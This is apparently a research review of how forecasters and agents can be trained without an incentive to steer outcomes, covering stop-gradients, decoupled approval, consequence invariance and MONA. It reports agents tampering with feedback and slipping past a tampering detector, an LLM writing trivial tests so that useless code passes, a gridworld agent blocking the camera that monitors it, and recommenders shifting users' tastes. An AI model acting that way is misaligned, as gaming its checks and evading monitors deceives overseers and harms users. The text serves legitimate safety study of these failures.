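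Many services refit to their whole log instead of the latest outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson show that if a forecaster trained this way by gradient descent converges, it also converges to a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of outright certainty. For the alarm, the remaining distance to 0.4 is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the log's length, so reducing it tenfold takes a log about a hundred times as long. Because convergence is this slow, the forecast may appear to have settled while it is still drifting.

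### Who picks among several fixed points?

The newspaper forecast of a bank run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for readers' response has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at these points. Training with a blocked gradient is stable only where the slope is below 1, so it can settle at 0.1 or 0.9 but moves away from 0.6. If outcomes aren't too noisy, a first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9.

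The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. A designer could choose it accordingly, but would need to know roughly where the boundary lies.

Choosing the forecast by its score would be worse. An accurate forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score is the same whether the bank is safe or failing. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which leads to a run 95% of the time and has an expected squared error of 0.054.

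Treutlein and Hudson consider blocked training safer because the resulting predictor reports accurate probabilities and doesn't choose the fixed point to serve a goal. They still think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence, since a system searching for a fixed point may change the world to find one.

They also describe how a similar process could occur inside a trained system. One part chooses a forecast to match the system's beliefs, and another updates those beliefs in response to the forecast. If each part simply responds to the other, they can agree only at a fixed point. If the forecasting part anticipates how the beliefs will change, it chooses the performative optimum instead. A stop-gradient in the training code doesn't determine which kind of reasoning the system learns.

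### Other ways to reach a fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the distance between the score-maximising forecast and the fixed point in random five-outcome worlds, which gives an idea of how much blocking could change a forecast. The distance averaged 0.152, and the middle half of the distances ran from 0.044 to 0.210. These figures compare the two targets, as the researchers didn't train forecasters with and without a stop-gradient.

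They also asked whether a different scoring rule could make blocking unnecessary. For two outcomes, some rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes, but they make accuracy matter much more at some probabilities than at others. With a response slope of at most 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, their rule makes accuracy near a probability of two thirds about 360 times as important as accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem to some degree, and that with three outcomes no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

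Competition can also weaken the incentive to steer. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market in which the event responds to the weighted average of many forecasts, and each trader is scored on its own forecast. A trader with little weight gains almost nothing by moving the average. If several equally influential alarm services competed this way, their forecasts would settle at 0.30 with two services, 0.39 with ten and 0.399 with a hundred. Competition therefore makes forecasts more accurate but also moves them further from the no-forecast answer.

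### Decoupled approval

Backpropagation can't use non-differentiable feedback, such as a supervisor's rating of an action. Policy gradients can, but they normally reintroduce the steering term. Decoupled approval removes it again by sampling two actions separately, one for the agent to perform and one for the supervisor to rate.

The alarm service could draw two forecasts independently, publish one and score the other. If each draw is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the shortage rate averages 0.30 whether the scored forecast is 0.1 or 0.3. A forecast of 0.1 then has an average loss of 0.25, and a forecast of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.21, so training favours 0.3, whereas it favoured 0.1 when the service scored the forecast it published.

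The same independence is the key to the proof by Uesato and colleagues that tampering leaves the average update unchanged. Let a be the performed action, k the rated action, δ(k) its true rating and c(a) the amount that tampering adds. The average policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(k) + c(a)) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. The sum splits this way because the agent draws a and k independently. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. All that tampering adds is noise.

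In the main experiment, agents collected apples in a 3D world. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so an agent could inflate the recorded feedback by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true feedback differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
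| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, under which the agent optimises each step separately and doesn't plan ahead to create chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients. The agent with secure feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it had nothing to gain from moving them, which suggests that the remaining cases were accidents.

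The detector's failure shows the advantage of removing an incentive over penalising the behaviour. The agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

These results come from two training runs per method. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which makes fewer mistakes than human supervisors would. The Q-learning version, which learns a value for each action, needs importance weights because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the weights, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

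### Gradients through long or discontinuous simulations

A designer with a simulator can block some paths and differentiate through the rest, but the slopes along the open paths may be wrong or very noisy, for example because of sudden jumps. In the alarm simulator with random draws, readers panic if the number drawn is below the forecast. For almost every draw, a tiny change in the forecast doesn't alter whether they panic, so backpropagation gives a slope of zero and misses the forecast's effect, which comes entirely from the rare draws right at the threshold.

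The simulator therefore behaves as if it contained an unintended stop-gradient. At p = 0.2, backpropagation gives an average slope of −0.2 when the true slope of the expected loss is 0.1, and averaging over more draws doesn't correct the error. The missing gradient does no harm to the incentives on a cut path, but on an open path it removes an effect the designer wanted to keep.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores the slope but adds noise. With a ramp 0.1 wide, the slope of panic is 10 on a tenth of draws and 0 on the rest, so it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3. With a ramp 0.01 wide, the standard deviation is about 10. A wider ramp reduces the noise but can introduce bias, because the simulated readers react differently from the original ones.

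Policy gradients handle jumps without this bias, but their variance tends to grow with the number of random steps in the simulation because each step adds noise to the estimate.

Long simulations cause problems even when every formula is smooth, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. If each step enlarges a small change by 10%, the change grows about 117-fold over 50 steps and almost 14,000-fold over 100. Small differences between runs then produce enormous differences in the gradient. If each step instead shrinks the change by 10%, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps.

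Stopping backpropagation after a fixed number of steps is a common way to reduce the noise, but it drops later effects on both open and cut paths. If a recommendation's effect on loyalty fades by 10% per step, a cutoff after ten steps captures only 65% of the total. The recommender would then undervalue loyalty, even though the designer chose to leave that path open.

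## Can retraining and model selection bring the incentive back?

A loss that ignores the cut path controls only the updates computed from that loss. Most services also run an outer loop around training, in which somebody tunes the learning rate, picks a checkpoint, or runs two versions side by side and keeps the better one. If that choice depends on results after deployment, it selects models by the ordinary loss, which includes the forecast's influence.

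Suppose the alarm service trains ten versions on withheld mornings only. Training moves every version's forecast towards 0.2, but chance scatters the forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.02. The company then publishes each version's forecasts for long enough to measure its loss precisely, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The loss after publication is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the company keeps the version with the lowest forecast, which is about 0.17 on average. If the company makes ten slightly varied copies of that version and repeats the selection, the forecast reaches 0 in about seven rounds. Further training between rounds would move it back towards 0.2, and the result would depend on whether training or selection had the stronger effect. Selecting on withheld mornings avoids the problem, because the version closest to 0.2 then has the lowest loss.

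Krueger and colleagues, whose recommender simulation appeared earlier, studied this effect. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. It is a problem when a learner exploits the shift to improve its score in a way the designer didn't intend.

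They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" if it is present but not revealed. The alarm's incentive to publish 0 is always present. Training on withheld mornings hides it, but the contest between published versions reveals it.

### Two unit tests

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the task is too hard, so Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

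The supervised test has no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variance from the other at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error and removes the other's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. Gradient descent compares each prediction only with the current numbers, so its updates don't account for the later reduction in error.

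The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The training objective counts only the current reward, so defection is the intended behaviour. Cooperation is a sign of failure, because it means the agent has learned to give up current reward for future reward. The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and a policy gradient trains it.

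The outer loop was population-based training, the selection procedure from the recommender simulation. After each fixed interval, it ranked the learners by their loss or reward on the last step, copied the best fifth over the worst fifth, and randomly changed the learning rates. Many tuning methods can influence a model only through settings such as the learning rate, but this one copies whole models, so it can select directly for parameters that shift the data.

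The gradient-trained learners almost never failed without the outer loop, but they often failed with population-based training and large populations, even though the inner loss was the same. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and failure became more common as populations grew and the intervals between selection steps shortened. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that does well by steering, and frequent selection gives that outlier more chances to spread.

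Some learners failed even with an interval of one step. Selection is then based on a single reward, so it can't be adding up future gains. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation instead, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and so starts from a better position.

In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and selection copies it over a cooperator. At the next step, the original defector follows its own defection and earns −0.5, while the copy, which took over a cooperator's position, earns 0.5. The copy's advantage lasts only one step. Soon every defector follows a defection and earns −0.5, less than the remaining cooperators, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators.

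To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximises the summed reward over each interval. This version failed only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the idea that population-based training can also fail through correlation.

### A failure without an outer loop

Correlation can cause failure even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect.

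But the agent usually repeats whichever action looks better and takes a random one only 10% of the time. Its record therefore contains many defections that followed defections, each worth −0.5, and many cooperations that followed cooperations, each worth 0. Whenever defecting looks better, the agent defects for a while, the average for defecting falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. In the other 20, it settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Extending runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 didn't end the failures.

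However, these failures occurred only when the researchers set the initial state to "cooperated" and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that an objective limited to the current step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but the one-in-three failure rate doesn't indicate how often ordinary Q-learning would fail.

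### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which separates each learner from the environment it has changed. The method runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop ranks the learners. A company with alarm services in twenty towns could rotate its models among the towns in the same way.

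With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up half a point, and the next learner to arrive collects the full point. Selection compares learners with each other, so cooperating gives a rival an advantage. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time. It worked less well in small populations with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

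In a harder simulation, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders and selected them for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times with and without selection. Selection made the recommenders learn faster and predict better, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the platform.

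Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the drift. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained with selection shifted users more than those trained without it once accuracy passed 60%, and less below that. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, testing a weak model could miss a problem that appears in a stronger successor. However, the pattern requires a roughly even initial mix of users and a user base that changes faster than interests do.

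Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment diverging. After a while, users' tastes differ between copies, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly in the next.

Farquhar and colleagues add the more basic criticism that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because a learner returns to the same copy after going through all the others. In the unit tests, an action affects only the next step, so its effect has gone by the time the learner returns. But with 20 recommenders, the learner returns after 20 steps, and a change in a user's tastes can easily last that long. In Farquhar and colleagues' version of the simulation, preferences drifted less with swapping at first, because the recommenders learned slowly. Later, swapping improved accuracy,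 and preferences ended up drifting more, which did not happen with the path-specific score.

### Consequence invariance

A stricter approach is to keep all deployment results out of training and selection. Bengio and colleagues require this for Scientist AI, the design that combines their disinterested predictor with separate code that decides what to publish. LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, calls this property consequence invariance.

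The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues place three restrictions on how a run approaches that target:

- The dataset stays fixed for the whole run, and nothing that happens after deployment enters it.
- The loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint may not reward or rank a predictor by the real, predicted or desired consequences of publishing its answers. Checkpoint selection uses only measurements on the fixed data.
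- No training signal passes back through a published prediction, which the predictor treats as an intervention.

The contest between alarm versions would break the checkpoint rule, but the rules do allow training on questions about consequences. A predictor incurs a loss if it wrongly predicts calm after a forecast of 0.9, but it gains nothing if the forecast causes calm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, restate the point in plainer terms and propose using the predictor to check other AI systems' actions before those actions take effect.

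A preference for certain outcomes might enter training without any explicit reward, so Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. They consider every way of reshuffling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike, so it can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

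They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, kept between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is accurate. If accuracy were the only requirement, the predictor could choose where the marker goes. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions symmetrically. If it forecasts 0.7 at position −3, it must forecast 0.3 at position 3, and at position 0 it must forecast 0.5.

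Such a predictor can't drive the marker to position 5 from both sides, but it could still drive the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also describes the formal requirement as hard to test from a predictor's answers, but suggests that a developer could write a loss that satisfies it by design.

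### What the safety bound assumes

Training might still produce a predictor that steers even without a reward for steering, so Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous one. In their setup, a safety filter withholds answers it rates as risky. They call a predictor dangerous if publishing its remaining answers would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount compared with publishing nothing.

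The theorem groups predictors by training loss. At any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level under random initialisation, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a level. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

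The proof takes only a few lines of algebra once both quantities are defined. Showing that they are small is harder, and the paper argues that they are without measuring them. It argues that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor serves as the safety filter for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

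That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, which the authors describe as a heuristic that the theorem doesn't need. A single flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate the harm in reassuring advice, could produce all 10,000 errors together. If one predictor in a hundred at some loss level had that flaw, the bound could be no lower than 1%. The authors answer that broad errors usually raise the loss and so move a predictor to another level. But the main theorem uses the worst level, so moving the predictor doesn't remove the problem from the bound. An appendix gives a sharper version that treats each level separately. The authors also concede there that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

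For the training factor, the argument is that the loss contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only through accidental correlation. In the unit tests, accidental correlation was enough to make Q-learning cooperate without any reward for doing so, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. However, the learner in that example collected data from its own actions, which a fixed dataset rules out.

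The design also assumes that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the filter. Many answers that each carry an acceptable risk could together carry an unacceptable one, and the developer has to check for this separately. The design further assumes that training doesn't start from a pretrained language model. Starting from one would change the initial share of dangerous predictors, and the argument about random initialisation wouldn't cover that case.

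Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a capable system trained to reduce prediction error may learn to make the world more predictable, whatever the training code leaves out. The reply is that a training run never scores the predictor on a world that its own answers have changed, so steering the world can't lower its loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

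Critics raised inner alignment failure as an objection to withheld episodes, and it is a worry here too. The reply is that a predictor with this failure would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, so the argument again depends on the two unmeasured quantities in the bound.

Another objection is that a system's answers may not honestly reflect what it internally represents, a problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI partly addresses this by requiring a component called the Explainer to write its reasoning as statements, whose probabilities the predictor then estimates. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should violate the laws of probability and incur a loss. Its designers acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it can't express in words.

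The design also faces the commercial objection that useful AI has to run experiments, search for information and use tools, and that a passive predictor would lose to systems that do. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in the surrounding code. A learned component could choose which tools to call, as long as success in its training means improving the predictor's fit to the fixed target. They accept that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude. A company facing competition might train its predictor that way, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the result.

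### When the next dataset contains the last forecasts

A fixed dataset goes out of date, so developers will retrain. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run's dataset to include the effects of earlier predictions as ordinary observations. Their model gives each release its own variables. A release's published answers can't have affected the data it was trained on, but an earlier release's answers can have, and the new predictor treats those answers like any other past event.

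Whether this works depends on what the records contain. Suppose the alarm service has published a shortage probability of 0.4 every morning, shortages followed 40% of the time, and the company compares two new models on that log. A model that forecasts 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0.24, and one that forecasts 0.2 has an error of 0.28. The model that agrees with the old forecast scores better, even though the log is fixed, because the old forecast helped to produce the outcomes.

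If every record includes the published forecast, a predictor can give different answers for "the service publishes 0.4" and "the service publishes nothing". But the log still contains no mornings without a forecast, so the posterior should remain uncertain about them, and the predictor's answer will depend heavily on the prior. The paper suggests deliberately creating small situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Episodes in which the service withholds its forecast would similarly provide data for the no-forecast case.

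Incentives across several runs are harder to rule out. According to the paper, a run doesn't reward a predictor for influencing the data used in a later run. But a developer may keep the architecture, settings or weights of the release that performed best in deployment. The paper's introduction says that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors, whereas its formal requirement covers the objective, updates and checkpoints of a single training process. A company could therefore meet the formal requirement in every run and still break the broader rule by using deployment outcomes to choose what it keeps for the next run.

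A series of releases chosen in this way resembles population-based training with a few learners and months between selections. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training caused failures only with large populations and short intervals, which suggests that the pressure would be weak. It would be stronger for a service that automatically compares thousands of configurations every hour. Choosing releases by their scores on withheld episodes would remove this pressure while still letting the developer learn from deployment.

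No experiment on consequence-invariant training seems to have appeared since Bengio and colleagues published the theory in June 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI, but gave no results. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

The two unit tests would be an easy place to start, although a single run on a fixed dataset should pass them almost automatically, since predictions can't change data already collected. A more informative test would use a chain of runs, where each release is trained on records that the previous one helped to shape and the developer can choose which line of models to continue.

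## What has been shown with language models?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model forecaster on withheld forecasts or otherwise cut the path through its readers. In the nearest safety experiment, Google DeepMind researchers trained language-model agents so that rewards from later steps did not influence earlier steps. The nearest forecasting work trains models on questions that have already resolved, so the forecasts can't have affected the outcomes, but its purpose was accuracy, not safety.

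### One step at a time

The DeepMind method is *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Sebastian Farquhar, the MONA paper's first author, also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more steps that achieve nothing on their own but together earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want. For example, an agent might disable a check and later exploit its absence.

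Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still do well on long tasks because the approval takes later steps into account. To train the agent, the researchers collect episodes as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard policy-gradient update.

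The paper's main theorem uses the same graphical test as the 2022 work. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action immediately affects.

MONA excludes all later rewards, which cuts out far more than a typical path-specific objective does. It therefore needs no default run, no record of a delicate state and no decision about which parts of the world are delicate. But it also excludes later effects that the designer wants, so the overseer's approval has to make up for that loss.

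An agent can still gain by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well, or by any trick that fits in a single step, such as flattery. As with withheld forecasts, a model could also misbehave because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

For a forecaster, the protection depends on when a step ends. If the alarm service's step lasts until the outcome is known, it includes the readers' reaction, and publishing 0 still earns the best score. If the step ends at publication, an overseer's approval has to replace the outcome in scoring the forecast, and the forecast can only be as good as the overseer's judgement.

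### Writing its own tests

The researchers' main language-model experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. In the first step of each episode, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. In the second step, it wrote the solution.

Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the solution was the share of the model's own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both used these rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the solution. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the solutions on separate, high-quality tests.

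After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. This function passes all ten tests and is eight characters shorter than the correct solution, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent repeated one test and wrote a function that returned a constant.

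The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Models trained the ordinary way earned more of the training reward than models trained with MONA, but they did badly on the separate tests. The MONA models wrote much better code.

Two features of the setup limit what can be concluded from this. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The approval also gave full marks for ten copies of one correct test, so MONA agents had no incentive to vary their tests. They probably wrote varied tests because the original model already tended to, and this approval would not have discouraged a model that started out writing repetitive ones.

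A second two-step experiment, in which the model reviewed loan applications, showed the same contrast between the methods. A third, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried colluding and never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### Blocking the camera

Longer episodes took too much compute with language models, so the researchers used a small gridworld. An agent on a four-by-four board is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every box and loses 0.01 for every move, so it can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so the move penalty never exceeds 0.5 and the second box is always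 worth the extra moves.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version. The last column shows Heath's own best run with a learned overseer.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
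| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The exact approval came from a policy that already solved the intended task perfectly, which a real overseer couldn't provide. The DeepMind team therefore added random noise to the approval in a simpler version of the agent, and varied the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards counted. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but too long a horizon brought back the camera trick. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer wouldn't normally know how many steps an unwanted strategy takes.

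Another experiment started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needs to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Heath's learned overseer combines two simple classifiers, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts hacking, and uses the difference between their outputs as the approval. The agent did not hack in this run, but this is weak evidence because it rarely completed the task and so had little opportunity to cheat. Heath ran most settings only once. The comparison of ordinary training with exact approval relies on Heath's released data. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the language-model experiments.

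### When approval depends on outcomes

Seeing what actions lead to could help an overseer judge them more accurately, but it can also undo the protection. In one language-model test, the DeepMind team let a frozen model finish each episode and used the resulting reward as approval. This is related to decoupled approval, since the agent no longer coordinates with its own future self. But the agent learned to influence the frozen model instead, so the unwanted behaviour returned.

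Consulting a good predictor can cause the same problem. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a plan will score, traders may foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, without anyone mentioning that it is a hack. The paper recommends basing approval on whether the overseer can see why an action would help, without observing its consequences.

That restriction prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on how well that expert would do from each state.

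The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring sufficient and the possible harm limited. They made an exception for cases where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

A language model can be trained to forecast past events if it is given only information from before they happened. Its answers can't change those outcomes, so training scores each answer against Y_default, the outcome when this model publishes nothing. For a single forecast, this score is the path-specific loss, and the designer can compute it without a simulator or withheld episodes.

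Many forecasting models learn this way. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote several forecasts for resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting market, and learned to prefer those closer to the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, along with news from before each prediction date. Its best ensemble had a Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) of 0.190.

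Other training sets are similar in size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 52,000 generated questions and 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes a set of 52,183 questions, with evidence dated more than 30 days before each question resolved.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training, with filters to remove anything published after each question's cutoff. On 265 questions, the model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, nearly tying with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256.

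Such filters matter because later information can easily slip in, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls temporal leakage. A leak trains the model to look up answers and makes it seem more accurate than it is. But it doesn't reward steering, because the outcome is still fixed.

The outcomes do include the effects of any forecasts that people saw, as in the alarm service's own log. Polymarket's prices are public forecasts, so a model trained on its questions learns what happens when traders and readers can see those prices.

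Training on a fixed set of past outcomes, which consequence invariance also requires, removes the reward for steering. However, Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might still start to steer when it knows its forecasts can influence the outcome.

Hudson's own experiments used small neural networks, not language models. Each network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated reader used the predictions to choose one. Hudson first trained networks to manipulate the choice, then removed the gradient that passed through the choice, which Hudson likens to training on historical data. Manipulation fell, but it fell faster and further when Hudson instead scored two different predictions from the same network against each other.

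Hudson also tested pretraining the networks on historical data, which made no major difference to the results. This suggests that pretraining on past events wouldn't stop a forecaster from learning to steer if later training rewarded steering.

### Live questions

On a live question, the model answers before the event is decided. If the developer keeps the answer private until then, the question is in effect a withheld episode. But if the answer goes to customers or guides bets in a market, it can influence the event through its readers.

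The effect of training on published answers depends on what the algorithm compares. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B makes four forecasts of each event, and training favours those that score better than the average of the four. All four are scored against the same outcome, so none gains an advantage over the others if the event becomes easier to predict.

If this were used with live forecasts in the alarm example, the service might draw forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 on the same morning and publish one of them.

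| Published forecast | Shortage rate | Expected loss of 0.1 | Expected loss of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

A forecast of 0.3 does better whichever forecast the service publishes, so training moves towards the fixed point at 0.4. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the service compared forecasts published on different mornings, and training favoured 0.1.

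Comparing answers to the same question has the same structure as the zero-sum scoring that Hudson recommends, which scores each forecaster by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The comparison could therefore weaken the incentive to steer, even in systems whose developers never considered the problem. But it doesn't produce the no-forecast answer, and no experiment seems to have tested it on forecasts that people act on.

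### Training without outcomes

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster, DeepForecaster, without any outcomes, because outcomes arrive slowly and training on them can reward lucky guesses. The model researches an unresolved question in segments. At the end of each segment except the last, it writes down its evidence and current probabilities and discards the rest.

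Another language model, without access to the event's outcome, rates each segment on its search, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, receives a reward of −1. Each rating serves as the reward for its own segment only, much as MONA rewards each step separately.

The better of two versions had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, compared with 0.192 for the same model before this stage of training and 0.184 for GPT-5.5. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better version scored 0.147, worse than the market's 0.134.

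These are the best results so far for a forecaster whose training reward can't depend on its influence over events. DeepForecaster can increase its reward only by getting higher ratings from the judge. The researchers didn't test whether it tries to influence readers, and good ratings may not always mean accurate forecasts. Other leading models made 150 attempts at 30 live questions, and the attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

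Making the judge better at predicting scores could also restore the incentive to steer. Chai and colleagues prove that ratings that match the expected final reward produce the same average update as real outcomes would, with less noise. For the alarm, a judge that accurately predicted the squared error after publication would rate a forecast of 0 highest. A judge that rated forecasts by their closeness to the no-forecast rate would instead rate 0.2 highest, but it would need a good estimate of that rate.
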